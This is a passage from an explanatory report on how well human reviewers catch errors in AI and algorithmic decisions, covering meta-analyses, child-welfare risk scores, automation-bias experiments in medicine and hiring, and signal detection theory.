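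The formula treats all errors as equally bad. In the WISeR trial, where clinicians review only refusals, a wrong refusal might do five times as much harm as a wrong approval. If 2 percent of 10,000 refusals were wrong, the clinicians would correct 80 wrong refusals and add 196 wrong approvals. Review would be worthwhile even though it raised the number of errors, because the 80 corrections would prevent as much harm as 400 wrong approvals would cause.

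The formula also assumes only two possible answers, so that changing a wrong one always makes it right. If the decision is how many days of nursing care to pay for, a reviewer can notice that the software's figure is wrong and replace it with another wrong figure. The catch rate should then count only changes that produce a right answer.

A high catch rate doesn't guarantee better decisions. DocBot, the imaginary hospital program from earlier, diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly, while doctors manage 80 percent. Suppose the doctors always use their own diagnosis, and are as accurate with the patients DocBot gets wrong as with the rest. Among 1,000 patients, they correct 80 of its 100 errors, a catch rate of 80 percent. But they also replace 180 of its 900 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, so the total number of errors doubles to 200. Doctors who are less accurate than the program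 can improve on it only by overriding it selectively, when they have some sign that a particular diagnosis is wrong.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

Most experiments on people and AI measure how well people do alone and with AI, rather than reporting a catch rate and a false override rate. Fewer also measure how well the AI does alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools such experiments in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies. It covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 *effect sizes*, each measuring the difference between two conditions in one experiment.

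The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy, speed or quality, so the researchers converted every difference to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If people average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 65, g is 0.5.

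People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of g = 0.53 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). This supports giving AI to office staff who work without it. But a bank that already uses AI and is deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know how the combination compares with the AI alone.

The closest figure to the effect of adding a person to a machine comes from the 171 effect sizes for which the experimenters had also tested the AI alone. In these, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18), a loss of 3.5 points on the test with a standard deviation of 10. This isn't exactly the effect of adding a person, because in some of the experiments the person was better than the AI. The comparison is also demanding, since an organisation has to choose between staff and software before it has seen the results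 of both.

The two averages are compatible. A person who is much worse than the software can improve a lot with its advice and still reject enough good advice to do worse than the software alone.

They are also averages over very different results. The researchers measured this *heterogeneity* with I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between the experiments and not chance. I² was about 93 percent for the first comparison and 94 percent for the second, so the average is little help in predicting what would happen in a particular hospital or bank.

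To explain some of the variation, the researchers looked for *moderators*, features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. People gained more from AI when the AI alone was better than they were, when it explained its output, and when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Dividing the task was also associated with better results compared with whichever of the two did better alone. But the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap, so these findings are leads for new experiments more than established causes.

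The loss is based on 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the gain. When the researchers dropped eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20. The gain of 0.53 may be too high, since smaller experiments tended to show larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The automation could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as only a sanity check. A second AI agent, from a different developer, checked another 30 at each stage and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations and sample sizes.

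### Does it matter who is better at the task?

The same three researchers had done an earlier meta-analysis by hand. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, with an effect size of 0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, yet their results are similar.

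Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the 2024 figures come mostly from simple systems that sort items into categories, and may not apply to current AI. The newer 2026 analysis eases that worry but excludes simple predictive models. These older systems are often the relevant ones for human review, because they usually produce credit scores and welfare risk scores.

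The 2024 analysis also split the experiments by whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by a g of 0.54.

One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same method and equally accurate AI. Participants saw an item with the AI's answer and then gave their own. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people with the AI 90 percent.

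In the bird task, errors fell from 27 in 100 to 10, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes. In the hotel review task, errors rose from 27 to 31, so participants introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits the DocBot arithmetic, in which a weaker reviewer has to be selective to help.

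If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, it weakens the case for human review as a safeguard, because adding a person lowered performance on the kind of task organisations tend to automate.

### More use, less accuracy

A reviewer can reduce accuracy even when she takes the job seriously. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict American high-school students' percentiles on a national maths test. A prediction of 70 meant that the student had done better than 70 percent of test-takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject, family background and the highest degree the student expected to get. They earned more for accurate predictions.

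For each block of five students, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The experimenters told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The experimenters had also picked human recommendations that never differed from the model's by more than two percentiles. One group had to submit the recommendations unchanged, while the human-in-the-loop group could change them freely.

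Having the final say made people more willing to use the model. They chose it 66 percent of the time when they could not change its recommendations, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But it also made the predictions slightly less accurate. The average error was 17.4 percentiles without adjustment and 18.0 with it, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

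Participants changed 63 percent of the recommendations, although the form already had the recommended number filled in. About a quarter of the recommendations had large errors, which the experimenters defined as being off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed these slightly less often than the rest (60 percent compared with 64 percent), and by less. The average change was 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for smaller ones.

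The participants had little chance of spotting the model's worst mistakes, because they saw the same nine facts as the model. If a student with an unpromising profile did brilliantly on the test, neither the model nor the person could have predicted it from the profile. Sele and Chugunova note that accuracy may depend on the reviewers' expertise and information. Their participants were not experts and received no feedback to learn from.

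The higher uptake could be valuable in other settings. If doctors will accept an accurate program only if they can overrule it, patients may be better off with the program and some bad overrides than without it. Higher uptake had no benefit in this experiment because the model and the other person were equally accurate.

### Reviewers who know more than the software

Staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have information that their software lacks. They hear reports of abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have also had a risk score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from county records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. In the original version, one model predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years, and another predicted whether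 someone would report the child again. Staff saw the higher of the two scores. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, although a supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate.

For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the tool, so some of the scores shown to staff were too high or too low. Deliberately showing wrong scores in real abuse cases would be unethical, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to study how staff acted when scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have produced, and looked at what staff had done.

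Staff often recognized when a displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the others. The results suggest that they had good reason, since investigators opened a welfare case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

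They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory. In the middle of the scale, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

These figures shouldn't go into the break-even formula, because a correct score isn't the same as a correct decision. The score predicts what will happen to a child over two years, while staff must decide whether a call justifies a visit now. A supervisor who rejects a correct label because the caller described nothing abusive may have made the right decision.

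De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff did fairly well. They could look up the correct records while the tool was using wrong ones, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff might catch fewer faults of this kind. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of child-abuse hotline staff, found that less experienced workers followed the risk scores more closely than senior workers who had started before the tool.

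### Fairer decisions, but uncertain accuracy

The Allegheny staff also reduced a racial gap that the tool would have produced alone. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a high score. They estimated that under this policy the county would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children, and that staff using the tool had cut the gap to 9 points.

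The county then sent the researchers better data, and the main result held up when they redid the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, so staff seem to have done more to keep the tool from widening the gap than to narrow it with the tool's help. Staff also investigated fewer children overall than they would have by following the tool alone, which makes it harder to tell how much of the difference came from choosing different families.

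In interviews, staff described judging the whole situation and allowing for the tool's weaknesses. A 2022 post of the same name by GroupLens, a university research lab, gives the example of a worker who searched a family's criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and saw a prison term from ten years ago as irrelevant to the family's present situation. A smaller gap in investigation rates isn't necessarily a better outcome. Cheng and colleagues note that a difference may be justified if one group of children really is at greater risk.

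The new data reversed the accuracy result. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, and staff using the tool for 46.5 percent. The tool's figure is now 48.4 percent and the staff's is 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which was more accurate.

Accuracy is also harder to define for a hotline worker's decisions than for identifying birds. The researchers measured it by the outcomes that the tool predicts, which are not quite what staff are trying to judge. And the decision itself affects the outcome, because an investigation can lead to a foster placement that would not otherwise have happened.

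### A trial that measured harm to children

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided part of this problem by using hospital records. They ran a 17-month randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see a risk score similar to Allegheny's for only some families, chosen at random.

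Children whose families were in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, although this difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). The teams shifted their investigations towards children in greater danger, without investigating more families overall or simply following the score.

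The teams had an advantage over the software, which could not use the text of the new report. A child with no earlier record might get a low score even if the caller described clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. A family with a long record might get a high score even if the new report described nothing that counts as abuse.

But the trial shows only the effect of giving workers a score. To measure the effect of adding workers to the score, the researchers would have had to let the software decide alone for some families, which was neither legal nor practical. They instead estimated the comparison statistically, and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the score would have done alone. That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than a randomised result.

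Child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, made much less use of a similar tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of the teams' meetings about 207 reports, for some of which the teams saw the score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but tended to disregard those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they often dismissed it, saying that the tool put too much weight on the past or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. Without data on what happened to the children, there is no way to tell whether the staff were right to trust their own judgment.

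### Advice is different from a final check

In all of these child-welfare studies, staff made the decision and the software advised them. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person also made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, so the analysis also provides little evidence about rules for sending some cases to people and leaving the rest to software.

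A clinician who checks an insurer's automated refusals is there to find the few that are wrong. In the hotel and bird experiments, the AI was wrong 27 percent of the time. If the insurer's software is wrong 1 percent of the time, she sees 99 correct refusals for each wrong one. Reviewers may catch a different share of errors when errors are this rare.

The false override rate also matters much more when errors are rare. At a machine error rate of 1 percent, reviewers who wrongly changed 2 percent of correct outputs would do more harm than good even if they caught every error, since they would fix 100 decisions in 10,000 and spoil 198. Average performance scores don't separate the false override rate from the catch rate. Experiments that plant wrong outputs come closer to measuring the catch rate. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024)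 found that incorrect AI support sways people's judgments.

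## How often do reviewers catch a wrong output?

When experimenters deliberately gave reviewers wrong outputs, some groups corrected only about a fifth of them, while others changed about four-fifths. The reviewers, tasks and errors all differed, so no single catch rate applies to human review in general.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI system was breaking down. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians (who still work under supervision) and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from the AI.

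The experimenters told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in its developers' tests. But the experimenters had set its answers by hand, so that it got nine of the first ten sounds right, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

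Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58 percent of its errors, compared with the 50 percent they would have caught by guessing at random.

In the first block, the AI was wrong about one sound in ten, but participants were wrong about almost two in ten. Even if they missed every AI error, they must have wrongly overridden at least 9 percent of its correct answers. The hypothetical bank reviewers in the break-even example wrongly changed only 2 percent.

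Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves, and it also provides a measure of their unaided accuracy. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but from the second block on, accuracy after seeing the AI's answer was below the unaided level. Some participants changed a right answer to a wrong one.

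Schlicker and colleagues expected people to do better if they judged before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but individual scores varied so much that the gap in the last block alone was less than two standard errors. The result is better evidence that judging first did not help here than that it did harm.

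Few participants noticed the breakdown. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 (12.5 percent) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the experimenters asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. In a hospital, a physician who corrects a few odd results without seeing a pattern would have no reason to report a fault, which could then affect other patients.

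Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging success. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. The second is that they do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first block, when the AI was good. In the other three blocks, the AI was so poor that they met the first standard, but they failed the second. A hospital could use the first standard to decide whether to have a reviewer, and the second to decide whether to use the AI.

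### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Most diagnoses have more possible answers than the two labels used for heart sounds. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also use conventional medical resources. A randomly chosen half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

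Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference in scores for the single most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points.

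These averages seem to understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If the sound ones worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. Neither figure can be converted directly into a catch rate. According to MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, the diagnosis score gave half marks for a reasonable alternative, so a physician could reject the wrong advice and still not get full marks.

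Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have had this effect. The trial can't rule that out, because nobody received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and physicians' reasoning, describes an earlier experiment that gives their objection some support. Physicians received identical wrong advice, which some believed came from an AI and others from a human expert, and the two groups' accuracy suffered to a similar extent.

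If physicians defer to advice in general, "automation bias" is a poor name for the problem, and a course on the weaknesses of chatbots may not address it. But a patient with a wrong diagnosis is no better off if a textbook would have misled the physician too, so a hospital that relies on physicians to catch a chatbot's errors mainly needs to know whether they do.

The comparison group is a bigger problem for the 14-point figure. The other physicians received good advice, so some of the gap may come from that advice helping them. To measure the harm from the errors, the trial would have needed a third group without ChatGPT.

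Sánchez points out that every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the trial does not show that the course was useless. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial on ways to reduce the effect.

### Contrary evidence after every case

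Reviewers might learn to distrust a system if they saw the result of each decision. In the first of two online experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

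Whatever their label, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. But physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and only 56 percent of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients in the first group would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 in the second. The wrong labels thus produced a real difference in recoveries, which seemed to confirm the labels.

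A physician could still have discovered the error by looking only at the patients who got the drug. A physician who gave it to 17 "less sensitive" patients would have seen about 12 recover, the same rate as in the other group. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The right answer for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. On average, the physicians rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

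The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that did nothing, so 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, though the correct rating for both was zero.

Vinas and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that it may have been sensible for the physicians to follow the labels. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them whether the AI was well tested or experimental. Physicians also learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This explains the early treatment decisions fairly well, but it is less convincing for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing the outcome of all 60 cases.

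The experiments don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular, because no group treated the same patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. An earlier version with members of the public, which did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI, had much the same result.

### Mammograms and experience

Experience seems to help, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues ran the 2023 mammography experiment mentioned earlier, in which wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate. The suggestions were BI-RADS categories, which rate how suspicious a finding looks on a standard scale, and the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. According to Sánchez, the researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then gave 40 more, 12 of them wrong.

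When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 percent and very experienced ones 46 percent. When the suggestion was right, all three groups did so 80 to 82 percent of the time.

These figures give the break-even point described in the previous section. The very experienced radiologists caught 45.5 percent of wrong outputs and overrode 17.7 percent of correct ones, so they would reduce errors only if the software were wrong more than about 28 percent of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 51 percent. This scoring is harsh because it treats choosing a neighbouring category as equal to missing a cancer. Still, the radiologists followed too much wrong advice and rejected too much right advice in the same session.

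Reviewers can see a wrong suggestion on the screen, but software can also fail to mark a problem. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 sets of mammograms, with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71 percent when working alone and 39 percent when working with the AI.

This comparison is particularly useful because the same people also read the same images without the AI. Some cancers are hard to see, and a reader might have missed them anyway. The readers missed 29 percent of the cancers without the AI, and about another 32 percent with it. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of images with many AI errors.

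### Reviewers who did better

Other experts resisted wrong advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The important question was whether the percentage was above or below 25. Across 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI only 67 times. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

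*Stuck on Suggestions* gives the rate of automation bias as about 7 percent (38 of 560 assessments). This figure measures something different from the mammography results, which look far worse. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, and those in which the expert and the AI made the same mistake, which a reviewer should ideally catch. A catch rate would use only the assessments in which the AI was wrong. The difference between the 38 and the 29 does show that seeing the AI's estimate left the experts with nine more errors than they started with.

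*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) reports the best reviewer performance of any experiment here. Expert annotators marked and labeled passages of text, with suggestions from software. They accepted more than 99 percent of fully correct suggestions. When the software marked the right passage but gave it the wrong label, the median annotator accepted the suggestion unchanged only 17 percent of the time.

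If every change was an improvement, these annotators had a catch rate of about 83 percent and a false override rate below 1 percent. They would then make the labels more accurate even if the software were wrong only a little more than 1 percent of the time. But they were less strict about where a passage began and ended, and in one version of the task they kept a third of the suggestions that marked the wrong stretch of text.

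Individual annotators also varied widely around the average. One annotator accepted 58 percent of the wrong labels, yet had been more accurate than average in an earlier stage of the task. An employer who chose reviewers by their skill at the task could easily have picked this person.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 participants checked suggested annotations that they believed came from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Participants who were more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors, and those aged 35 or over left fewer errors uncorrected than younger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that automation bias persists with newer AI tools.

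The finding on scepticism conflicts with that of Vinas and colleagues, who found in their first experiment that physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how they used the drug. The annotation experiment was better able to detect a small effect because it had more than 20 times as many participants, about half of whom had answered questions about their attitudes a week earlier. The tasks were also very different, so both results could be right.

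People may try harder when the task is part of their job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares ten studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the ten recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them about matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts a task from their own field. Three of the ten that found bias also did this, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

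This is only a partial explanation, because the medical experiments tested professionals on work they do for a living. Physicians listening to hearts and radiologists classifying mammograms both missed a large share of the errors. They might have been more careful with real patients.

### A biased system

Calculating a catch rate requires judging each output as right or wrong, but discrimination often can't be seen in a single output. If software recommends a man over a woman for one job, he may be the better applicant, and the bias appears only when someone compares many recommendations.

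The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would keep such bias out of their decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

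One group decided without help. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The experimenters told the third group that the AI used gender and nationality and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. With the fair AI, this gap disappeared, and with the generic AI, it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

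This result is odd because the professionals didn't rely much on either AI. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had chosen at random. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. But recommendations that change few decisions can still bias the overall results if they nearly always push in the same direction.

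The payment may have contributed. Most participants could earn the most by following the AI every time, whether or not it discriminated. Real recruiters face a similar conflict if their employer rewards them for successful hires and does not check whom they reject. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's short account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination; someone also has to look at the decisions as a whole.

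### How the experiments compare

| Study | Reviewers and task | Wrong outputs | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and final-year students, heart sounds | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% | First block with last block | Accuracy fell from 81% to 58% |
| Qazi and colleagues, first trial | 44 physicians, written cases | 3 of 6 cases | Physicians with unaltered advice | Reasoning score 14 points lower |
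| Vinas and colleagues | 105 and 118 physicians, imaginary patients | Labels unrelated to recovery | "Highly" with "less" sensitive patients | 89% and 56% got the drug, then 78% and 37% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammograms | 12 of 40 suggestions | Correct suggestions | Right in 20–46% of cases, compared with 80–82% |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers, mammograms | Cancers the AI missed | Same readers without AI | Found 39%, compared with 71% |
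| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Medical experts, tissue samples | AI estimates on the wrong side of 25% | Experts' own first estimates | 38 correct judgements lost in 560 |
| *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* | Expert annotators, text | Wrong labels on the right passages | Correct suggestions | Median annotator accepted 17%, compared with over 99% |
| *Bias in the Loop* | 2,784 annotators | Wrong suggestions from an AI | Corrections that took less work | Fewer corrections when they took extra work |
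| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 hiring and lending professionals | AI that favoured men and Germans | Fair AI | Followed both equally often |

### Artificial error rates and short sessions

Many of these systems were wrong far more often than any an organisation would knowingly use, because testing reviewers at a realistic error rate would take too many cases. Dratsch and colleagues planted 12 errors in 40 mammograms. Each radiologist would have had to read 1,200 mammograms to see 12 errors at a realistic rate of, say, 1 percent.

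These experiments may overstate or understate how often reviewers catch errors at work. Frequent errors give participants more chances to notice that something is wrong, so they may be more alert than reviewers at work. But several experiments tried to make the system seem reliable, by showing a run of correct answers or claiming 96 percent accuracy, which may have made participants less alert. Reviewers who have used a system for months may also know its typical mistakes, which participants had no chance to learn.

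The planted errors may also be unlike real ones. Schlicker and colleagues made their AI fail quickly and completely, but note that a real fault might be subtler or come and go. They also can't separate the effects of the AI's wrong answers and the mismatched pictures in the last block. An obvious error, such as a pregnancy diagnosis for a man, should be easier to catch than a plausible one, so the catch rate depends on which errors the experimenters plant.

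Most participants had less information than they would have at work. The physicians who judged heart sounds couldn't examine the patient or check vital signs, and participants in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues knew only a label and an outcome. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who could look up the correct records, often recognised scores that were too low. Such extra information could raise the catch rate considerably, although fatigue, interruptions and a full waiting room could lower it.

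Short sessions also can't show how reviewers change over time. Reviewers might learn where a system fails, or stop looking because it so rarely does. Sánchez describes a study in Poland that suggests they might also lose skill. Nineteen experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unaided colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of unaided ones in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If AI caused the drop, a catch rate measured when a hospital first installs a system could overstate how many errors reviewers catch a few months later.

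## Why do reviewers miss errors?

A reviewer can miss an error because she sees nothing wrong with the output, or because she has doubts and lets it through anyway. *Signal detection theory* measures these two problems separately. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose it as the framework for studying people who oversee AI.

### Sensitivity and threshold

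Suppose a clinician is checking software's refusals of medical claims, and each file gives her some degree of suspicion that the refusal is wrong. Wrong refusals tend to make her more suspicious than correct ones, but some correct refusals look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The simplest version of the theory treats suspicion as a number that follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve for each kind of refusal, with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages of the two curves is her *sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is zero, wrong and correct refusals look the same to her. She objects when her suspicion exceeds her *threshold*, k.

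If zero is the point halfway between the two averages, then wrong refusals average d′/2 and correct ones −d′/2. The share of each that lies above her threshold is:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − k)

false override rate = Φ(−d′/2 − k)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. With d′ = 1.5 and k = 0, she catches 77 percent of wrong refusals and wrongly overrides 23 percent of correct ones. If she raises k to 0.75, she requires stronger evidence before overriding a refusal. Her catch rate then falls to 50 percent and her false override rate to 7 percent, even though she can tell wrong refusals from correct ones as well as before.

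A low catch rate alone therefore doesn't show why reviewers miss errors. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the inexperienced radiologists rejected about a fifth of the AI's suggestions whether these were right or wrong, so their d′ was close to zero. It was about 0.8 for the very experienced radiologists and above 3 for the best text annotators in the previous section. These conversions are rough because both tasks had more than two possible answers, but they suggest that the inexperienced radiologists would not have done better just by being more suspicious.

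### Why rare errors are missed more often

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on the costs and benefits of each outcome, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. If all mistakes are equally bad, the clinician should object only when the refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. If a share *e* of refusals are wrong, that gives:

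k = ln((1 − e)/e) / d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, k is zero when half the refusals are wrong. When 5 percent are wrong, k rises to 1.96 and she catches only 11 percent of the errors. When 1 percent are wrong, she catches about 1 percent of them. A reviewer of this ability who wants as few errors as possible is right to approve nearly everything the software does.

A reviewer should object more often if a missed error does more harm than a wrong override. If a missed error does ten times as much harm and 5 percent of refusals are wrong, the best threshold for objecting is 0.43. At that threshold, she catches 63 percent of the wrong refusals and overrides 12 percent of the correct ones.

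People seem to need stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When tools were rare, participants also gave up sooner on images without one.

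*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on such searches. Each compared targets that appeared in 40 to 60 percent of trials with targets that appeared in at most 30 percent. Participants had a much higher threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare (g = 1.80, 95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to show larger shifts in threshold, so the true average may be lower. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough reported data to be included.

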